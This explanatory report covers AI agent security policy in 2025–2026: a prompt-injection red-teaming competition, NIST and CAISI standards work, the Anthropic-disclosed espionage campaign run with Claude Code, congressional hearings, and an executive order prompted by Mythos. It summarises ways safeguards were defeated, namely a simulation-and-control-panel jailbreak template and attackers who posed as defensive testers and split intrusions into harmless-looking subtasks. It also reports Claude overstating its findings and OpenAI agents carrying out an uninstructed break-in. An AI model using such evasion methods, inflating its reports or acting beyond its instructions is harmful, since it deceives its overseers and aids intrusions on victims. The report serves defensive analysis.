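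After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others, so an attacker who can break the most resistant model has a good chance of breaking the rest. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. One template, in which the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. They recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping outside text away from the decisions that control them, as well as training models to resist attacks.

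These percentages do not predict how often criminals will succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. The organizers also asked vendors to turn off their filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. On the other hand, the totals include clumsy attempts by beginners. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity.

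Other tests give very different figures for the same model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks hidden in data succeeded 26.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.0% in the competition. The DTap rate for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 was about 66%. Even within one test, the choice of attacks can favor some models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test using an automated attacker, which Gray Swan trained partly on techniques from its competitions. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude.

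Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues on Gray Swan's website that even a 0.5% attack success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside items a day. But the rate applies only to attacks, and most emails are not attacks. An agent that met ten such attacks a day would be hijacked about once every 20 days. The risk is much greater when one attacker can easily send a thousand attempts, since about five would succeed. Gray Swan sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

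CAISI receives all the attacks, including those the organizers did not publish. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes CAISI's plans to use the data to improve its own tests, which have already included a comparison of American and DeepSeek models. Gray Swan intends to hold new competitions every quarter with new scenarios and models. CAISI found in January 2025 that the existing attacks had gone out of date, and the new competitions would address that problem.

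### The request for information

On January 8, 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (docket NIST-2025-0035), which was open for comment until March 9. CAISI wanted to hear about three kinds of risk. An attacker might feed a model malicious data, either in training or in use. Someone might have built a hidden backdoor into the model. Or an uncompromised model might do damage without any attacker (uninstructed action), for example by following its goal literally in a harmful way.

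The request contains 24 questions under five headings:

- **Threats.** What risks do agents face that ordinary software does not, and what changes when several agents work together?
- **Defenses.** Which controls work on the model, on the software around it and through human oversight? Where do existing cybersecurity practices not fit?
- **Assessment.** How can a company test an agent's security and detect incidents? What should a model's developer tell the companies that build agents with it?
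- **Surroundings.** How can an operator limit an agent's access, watch what it does and undo unwanted actions? Could anyone track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet?
- **Other matters.** Where are research and government help most urgent, and what are other countries doing?

CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time, including the one on undoing an agent's actions. It mainly wanted answers from security researchers and companies that build or use agents, and said it would use the answers in its tests and in voluntary guidelines.

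Perplexity, an AI search company that also sells agents, sent a detailed response, which Li and colleagues later published. Office systems commonly give employees broad access on the assumption that most people are honest, fear the consequences of being caught and work fairly slowly. Li and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents, which can misuse the same access at machine speed. An agent also chooses its own steps, so an administrator cannot easily predict what access it will need. They therefore want to rethink "least privilege", the rule that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. CAISI's request had listed the rule among the practices that organizations already apply to agents.

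In its request, CAISI set aside ordinary software flaws to focus on risks that come from the model. Li and colleagues respond by pointing to a flaw in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, that let an attacker run code on the user's computer after a single click. The model played no part in the attack. They conclude that people who assess agents must also examine the software built around the model. This seems right, because a company that installs an agent takes on both kinds of risk.

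Li and colleagues recommend several layers of defense. Filters and better training stop some attacks, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment) limits the damage from others. For actions with serious consequences, fixed rules outside the model should determine whether the agent can proceed. In Maria's case, such a rule could block any calendar change she had not confirmed, regardless of how the newsletter affected the model. Li and colleagues also warn that when agents work in teams, an attacker who hijacks an agent with little access may be able to use it to send instructions to one with more, and that it can be hard to tell afterward which agent was responsible.

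### Standards and identities for agents

On February 17, 2026, while the request was still open, CAISI launched a broader program. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work. NIST will help industry write standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. It will support open protocols, which are shared rules for connecting agents to tools and to each other. It will also research agent security and identity. The National Science Foundation contributes by funding the security of open-source projects.

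The initiative is as much about trade as security. NIST worries that companies will hesitate to adopt agents they do not trust or that cannot work together, and it wants American technology to dominate. CAISI planned to hold meetings, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from using AI. The guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative could lead to guidance that shapes what buyers require of suppliers, as NIST's cybersecurity work has.

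The identity project, which belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST center that builds example security systems from commercial products, has made more visible progress. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments between February 5 and April 2 on how to identify agents, check their credentials, limit their access and record what they do. It also asked how to prevent hijacking and reduce the damage when it happens.

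The proposal relies mostly on existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. Suppose Maria's agent had its own identity and an OAuth token (a digital pass) that covered only her email. If the newsletter fooled the model, the calendar service would still reject the request, and its records would show that the agent had made it, not Maria. This protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it fails if Maria has also given the agent access to her calendar, as many people would want to.

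By August, NIST had found that many users did not follow even basic practices. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the comments, describes people giving agents their own passwords and leaving permanent access keys in unprotected files. It also warns against asking users to approve too many actions. People who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so requiring approval may stop very few harmful actions.

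Readers of the post disagreed about NIST's approach. Some welcomed the return to basic principles. Others argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there, and one company wanted an entirely new technical foundation. Several of the critics have products to sell, but their point about permissions is sound, because a hijacked agent can do a lot of harm with access its user deliberately gave it.

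*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. According to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback with no fixed deadline. It still plans a practice guide with worked examples.

The control overlays are further behind, but they may eventually have more force. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, such as rules for managing accounts and keeping logs. Federal agencies must choose controls from it for their systems. An overlay adapts the catalog to one kind of technology by specifying which controls to use and how, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and teams of agents.

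The agent volume comes last in the publication order. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) planned drafts of an overview and a volume on predictive AI by the end of June 2026, and a final version of the whole series in 2027. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page announced the project's new name but still offered only an outline of the predictive AI volume. The first drafts seem to be late, and NIST had listed no draft for agents. For now, agencies that install agents have to adapt the general catalog themselves.

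The more recent *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) does concentrate on agents. NIST released it on November 9 as a draft catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, with a separate index of attacks on agents. Hamin was also one of the competition paper's CAISI authors. NIST is taking comments on the draft until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The draft provides a common vocabulary for testers and standards writers but does not specify which protections an organization should install.

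### Attackers with agents of their own

Nearly all of this work protects people who use agents, and it does much less for the victims of criminals who use agents to attack. CAISI said in its request that it was not seeking "feedback on the misuse of AI agent systems to carry out cyberattacks". Booth and colleagues also excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, which would include a criminal's agents. Parnes (2026) similarly complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

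CAISI's request refers to NIST AI 800-1 on misuse, so CAISI could argue that it deals with misuse in other work. But that guidance is apparently still a draft, while NIST's agent projects have continued. The division of work would be easier to defend if the misuse guidance were also progressing.

Protecting agents does hinder some attackers. A criminal who hijacks a company's agent and makes it run a malicious program can get into the company's network and continue with an ordinary cyberattack. Better credentials also help, because a stolen access key that expires within minutes, or works only for the program it was issued to, is of little use to a human thief or an agent. Answers to CAISI's question about tracking agents on the open internet could also lead to ways of spotting hostile ones.

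These benefits apply only to agents that the defender controls. A criminal can run an open-weight model on a rented server and use it to attack a hospital that has no agents. The criminal will not register the agent's identity or follow NIST's overlays, and the agent's resistance to hijacking does not protect the hospital. The hospital needs to patch its software promptly and monitor its network well, and it benefits if developers make their models harder to misuse. Finishing the misuse guidance would therefore help such victims more than extending the agent projects.

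## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude and the hearings that followed

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, had used its model Claude to do most of the work of an espionage campaign. Congress had already held a hearing on the campaign when CAISI left attackers' own agents out of its January 2026 request. Anthropic's account is unusually detailed, but almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes only from Anthropic.

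### How the campaign worked

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run code on its own, and connected it to common open-source security testing tools.

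Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators lied to it, saying that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and none of the copies could see the larger plan.

A person chose each target. Claude then examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found. People decided whether to break in, whether to use the passwords Claude had collected, and which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying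 a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and the operator reviewed the results in five to 20 minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In an earlier case, which Anthropic reported in summer 2025 and calls "vibe hacking", people still directed the operation throughout.

Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, without giving an exact number. Claude's mistakes also slowed the operators, who had to check everything it reported. Claude often overstated its findings, and it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

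One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, the company traced the campaign, closed the accounts it found, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

### Doubts about the account

Anthropic's report contained no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other organizations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized this omission, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the disclosure "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic later told Congress that it had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. This may have helped those partners, but it did not let independent researchers check Anthropic's account.

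The attribution to China is also hard to check. Anthropic cites the network the group used to hide its location, the similarity of its targets to known targets of Chinese hacking, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Another country's hackers could imitate those hours. The network may be better evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

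Later publications have added little independent confirmation. For example, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the campaign as the first publicly reported case of its kind, but its sources on the campaign are Anthropic's report and commentary by others.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more help from AI models than other users do. A plausible explanation, based on Anthropic's account, is that the operators asked for small jobs of the kind that professional testers request every day and put considerable effort into disguising the purpose.

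The figure of 80% to 90% is less reliable than it looks, because Anthropic does not explain how it counted and variously describes the figure as a share of "tactical work", of the campaign's tasks and of work that people previously had to do. Anthropic also argues that the speed of the requests, often several per second, proves that an autonomous model was at work. Nobody types that fast, so a program must have been sending the requests, but the speed does not show how many of the decisions Claude made and how many the operators had written into the program beforehand.

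Building that program took a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called it the hardest part of the system, according to Lawfare. Klein thought one person using the finished program could do the work of about ten. If the percentage covers only the attacks themselves, it leaves out the work of building the program.

Beaumont also objected that the attackers had invented nothing new. Anthropic agrees that they used known techniques, and Lawfare replied that open-source tools were to be expected. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much it matters that an AI agent can carry out known techniques. It could matter a great deal to a spy agency short of skilled hackers, because the same staff could attack many more targets. But nobody has published how often this group succeeds without an agent, so the campaign is better evidence of speed than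 of a higher success rate.

Some critics suspected a political motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic does want new government policies, and its representative asked Congress for several a month later. But the disclosure also embarrassed the company, because its safeguards had failed and its product had helped foreign spies. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to seek independent evidence, but they do not make its account false.

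### The letters and the December hearing

On November 26, 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and two subcommittee chairmen, Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen, invited Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify, according to the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that the committee had asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian. Both companies sent other people, while Quantum Xchange's chief executive, Eddy Zervigon, came in person.

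The official record of the December 17 hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes these requests:

| Witness | Position | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities | A legal basis for CAISI's testing; faster sharing of threat information; AI tools for defenders; limits on chip exports to China |
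| Royal Hansen | Google's vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering | Common security standards for AI; wider use of AI to find and repair flaws; replacement of outdated systems |
| Eddy Zervigon | Chief executive of Quantum Xchange | Money and earlier deadlines for adopting encryption that can resist quantum computers |
| Michael Coates | Founding partner of the cybersecurity investment firm Seven Hill Ventures | Information sharing; automated defenses; disclosure of the AI models used in software |

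Everyone favored more information sharing, but it was unclear who in the government should receive the information. Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic, and Graham could not name one. Representative Dale Strong asked how much the department and CISA could see when criminals misuse AI tools. Graham did not know that either. Representative Morgan Luttrell complained that agencies kept passing responsibility to each other and that he could find nobody in charge.

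Representative Shri Thanedar wanted a ten-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on January 30, 2026. The law gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share information about threats. Hansen and Coates supported a renewal. Renewal would protect companies that choose to share, but it would not require AI developers to report misuse.

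Thanedar and Representative Seth Magaziner, both Democrats, spent much of their time on President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Graham argued in his written testimony that existing export controls had kept Chinese developers behind, so the group had to use an American model, which allowed Anthropic to notice and stop it. With enough chips, he wrote, Chinese companies could train equally capable models without American safeguards, and "we simply won't see the attacks coming".

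The argument about visibility is sound, but it also benefits Anthropic, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. The controls also cannot restore visibility over open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded.

Magaziner suggested that AI companies should immediately flag anyone who asks for help finding vulnerabilities. This would flag some attackers, but also many programmers checking their own software. When Magaziner asked what regulation could guarantee basic safeguards, Hansen pointed to Google's voluntary security framework.

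Some members described the campaign in stronger terms than the evidence supported. Magaziner called it an attack "against our country", and Ogles called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Graham's written testimony mentions foreign governments and global companies. Neither the testimony nor Anthropic's report names an American victim, although some of the companies may well have been American.

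At the end of the hearing, Ogles proposed an outside working group that would report to the committee. In June 2026, he listed the committee's work on the subject as roundtables, hearings, briefings and an investigation, but no working group. Garbarino and John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, had opened the investigation in April to examine the security risks of Chinese AI models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

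In written answers after the hearing, Graham asked Congress to authorize CAISI permanently and to set up formal channels between AI developers and the government. He also called control over computing power "the single most important structural safeguard we have", giving it higher priority than he had in his opening statement.

### The June hearing

When Ogles's subcommittee met again on June 4, 2026, members were more concerned with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, than with Claude Code. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that Anthropic had first offered it to about 50 large companies, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 two days before the meeting.

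Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, asked for grants to help operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. She also wanted companies and the government to go beyond sharing information and disrupt attackers' infrastructure, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. As an example, she said Google had taken down a network in January that more than 500 hacking groups and other attackers had used, some to hide their location.

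Jack Cable, chief executive of the software security company Corridor, doubted that finding more flaws would be enough. Anthropic had reported 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos to software makers, but only 6%, or about 90, had been fixed. Cable wanted Congress to fund a multibillion-dollar nonprofit to rebuild important open-source software so that whole classes of flaws are impossible. He also asked for security requirements for AI-written code in the government and public support for American open-weight models.

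Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said he had not come to advocate particular policies, but he called for better ways to test AI models and clearer rules on what competing companies may discuss. His main concern was distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A foreign company can use it to copy an American model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole said the forum's members had not discussed how to counter this because they feared breaking antitrust law.

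Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that intelligence agencies with early access to powerful models could find serious flaws and keep them secret for their own spying, leaving everyone else exposed. He wanted more openness about how agencies use AI and a requirement that federal agents get a warrant before searching Americans' communications in intelligence databases.

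The sharpest disagreement was over access to the most capable models. Magaziner was grateful that Anthropic had given defenders a head start with Mythos, but he pointed out that nothing had forced it to, and that another company could sell such a model to the highest bidder. He asked whether the government should require testing before release. Cable preferred to keep testing voluntary and get good models to defenders quickly, since open-weight models were only a few months behind.

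Cable identifies a limit on what mandatory testing could achieve, but does not refute Magaziner's point. A few months are valuable if software makers use them to repair flaws, though the 6% figure suggests that many would need more than early access to do so.

Small organizations have even less capacity. Ogles asked how rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities could benefit from advanced AI tools when many struggle with basic security. Cable answered that many of their weaknesses could be fixed without the best models, and that the companies selling them software should do more of the work. When Representative Vince Fong asked how such organizations could keep up with thousands of newly discovered flaws, Cable recommended using AI to detect attacks and, in the longer term, making the software more secure.

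Members did not settle who should test models. Magaziner understood the executive order to give the Treasury the main role, while other proposals would give that role to the Commerce Department or CISA. Meserole praised CAISI's expertise but did not endorse a particular agency for the job. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release and that Congress should not override state AI laws in the meantime.

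Ogles asked the witnesses to send him proposals on antitrust law and promised to watch how CISA carried out the executive order. Magaziner urged members to force a House vote on a Republican bill to stop the chip sales. The bill had passed in committee but had not reached the floor. Congress held further hearings on AI and cybersecurity in the autumn.

### Later cases and the scale of misuse

At the June hearing, Joyce said Google had found its first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The criminals had built their own software around an existing model and did not have access to the newest ones. This supports Cable's view that restricting the best models would not stop every attacker, but Joyce did not describe an agent carrying out a whole attack.

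A second case involved an agent more directly. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a Chinese-speaking hacker who used an agent based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The agent found targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand. The hacker's use of Chinese is not evidence that they worked for the Chinese state.

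The DeepSeek case also weakens part of Graham's argument for chip controls. Chinese-speaking attackers do not always need an American model, so American developers cannot count on seeing them. But the hacker's reliance on manual work fits Graham's claim that the available Chinese models were still less useful for attacks.

Developers continue to find misuse of their own products. Malpedia, an online catalog of malicious software, lists dozens of group codes for a September 2026 Anthropic report on the misuse of its models. The number of codes is not a count of AI-run break-ins, because Anthropic's misuse reports also cover other kinds of abuse. A count of malicious use should also exclude the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being instructed to.

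The public evidence on malicious use of AI agents consists of a few well-described cases, all reported by companies that sell AI or security services. It is enough to conclude that hackers now use agents against real targets, and Anthropic's evidence that a state does so is fairly strong. But the cases are too limited to estimate how many attacks involve agents or how much damage they cause.

The true number of cases is probably higher than the known number. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not what they do with other companies' models or open-weight ones. A victim may never learn that an agent was involved. Ramirez noted in June that CISA had yet to finish its first rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks, and that most such attacks went unreported.

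Woodward and Rogoyski report that the known campaigns mainly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into well-maintained systems. That may be true of past attacks, but it is a poor guide to future ones. In March 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. By July, the strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, got through a simulated corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts. Mythos can also find previously unknown flaws, which even a careful organization cannot patch until a fix exists.

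## Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, 12 days after he called off the signing of a nearly identical draft. His administration had opposed regulating AI, and the order imposes no duties on AI developers. But it commits federal agencies to testing the hacking abilities of new models and helping repair the flaws that such models find. The main reason for the change was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

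### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote exploits for many.

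Anthropic described three of these discoveries after the software's maintainers had fixed them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another had remained in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

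Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. NIST's draft misuse guidance had suggested much the same approach, giving verified defenders access first. In October, Anthropic announced a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

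Independent tests also showed a clear advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

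The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. No staff or software actively defended it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

Those first results came from an early version of Anthropic's model. In May, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

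Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch found the evidence on discovering flaws harder to interpret. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious vulnerabilities at more than three and a half times their 2025 rate, but Anthropic's free credits had funded much more searching. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

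If models mainly get better at writing exploits, defenders have less time between learning of a flaw and facing attacks that use it. Policies that speed up repairs then help even if the number of known flaws stays the same.

### The Treasury and the banks

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. Regulators consider all the invited banks important to the stability of the financial system.

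In one of Anthropic's published examples, the company's security team used the model to break into a web browser so that a hacker's site could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. None of the examples specifically involved a bank's own systems.

The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about the financial system, not the dispute.

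Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned discussions with officials but made wider use of such models conditional on better safeguards. The two accounts leave unclear who would decide when the model was safe to release, and no formal process existed to settle the question.

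In early May, Bessent told Fox News that one language model had made a "step change" in power and that other companies' models would follow. Anthropic's caution could not protect the banks if a competitor released a similar model without warning.

### From the May draft to the signed order

Officials from several agencies negotiated the order for weeks, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Their draft would have let companies voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days. At least two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, indicated that they supported this.

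The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already in flight. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, blame the cancellation on the lack of a settled process for resolving disagreements over AI.

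Accounts conflict over who changed Trump's mind. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump spoke between Wednesday night and Thursday morning with Elon Musk, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, an adviser and former AI czar. Musk said Trump spoke to him only after deciding not to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Sacks's role is better supported, since several news organizations describe it and his objections are known. He argued that companies already cooperated with the government, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory.

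Other Trump allies wanted a tougher order. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Some people involved in the negotiations also wanted a mandatory system.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the draft. Executives at several large AI companies also warned that their models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend, and Sacks joined a final meeting by phone on Monday, June 1. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day.

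The main change from the May draft was to cut the government's early access to AI models from 90 days to 30. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* calls this a compromise, because technology companies had asked for 14 days. The complete draft, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, otherwise matches the signed order almost word for word.

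Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, and that Sacks kept the system voluntary. Both features were already in the May draft, so the two men may have secured them earlier or defended them in the final talks. The shorter period is the only major concession that came after the canceled ceremony.

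### Section 2: defending existing systems

Section 2 covers the networks and software that attackers might target. It contains six tasks, five due within 30 days (by July 2) and one within 60 (by August 1). By early December, only two had clear public results.

| Clause | Task | Lead | Due | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | None apparent |
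| 2(b) | Prioritize the defense of military information systems | Defense Department | July 2 | None apparent |
| 2(c) | Issue binding directives and guidance; expand AI defensive tools; help others get access to them | CISA | July 2 | Patching directive issued June 10; the rest is unclear |
| 2(d) | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 | Announced July 14 as already operating |
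| 2(e) | Determine whether federal grants can support AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | None apparent |
| 2(f) | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | None apparent |

Agencies may have finished other tasks without announcing it, especially the first two, which concern military and classified networks. Those two are also hard to judge because the order directs officials only to "prioritize" defense through "appropriate and expeditious action", which could describe almost any new security measure.

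Clause 2(c) requires CISA to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, expand programs that offer AI-based defensive tools, and make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools can include the most powerful AI models. The patching directive addresses the defense of federal systems but does little for the small hospitals and utilities that members of Congress asked about two days after the order was signed.

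The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. It also finds it unclear how agencies would pay for expanded help to states and local authorities.

### CISA's patching directive

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, eight days after the signing. It replaces a simple race to patch everything with four questions about each vulnerability:

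- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give control of the system?
- Is there evidence that attackers are already using the flaw?

When all four answers are yes, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. When fewer are yes, it can have longer. For example, the three-day deadline applies to a flaw that lets automated tools seize an agency's public web server and that criminals are already exploiting. If a flaw is in an isolated office program and has no known attacks, the agency might wait until the next regular upgrade to fix it.

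CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials who say AI has greatly increased how fast people find flaws. They cite figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that in 2025, organizations completely fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities CISA lists as under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

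CISA analyzed one large agency and found that only 1% of its vulnerabilities would need a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common and doubts that more than 100 agencies can meet them. The deadlines could indeed become more common as models get better at writing exploits, since a flaw that is hard to exploit automatically today may be easy for next year's agents.

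CISA probably began work on the directive before the order. It had already discussed the new deadlines with several agencies, which would have been hard to do in eight days. CISA said the directive reflected the order's priorities, and the order may have sped up the directive's release.

Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the repair deadlines, so it is too early to know whether they will succeed. The directive also has some effect outside government. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, is requiring providers to adopt its matching rules by the same date. Neither the directive nor the FedRAMP rules apply to cloud companies that don't sell to the government.

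### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

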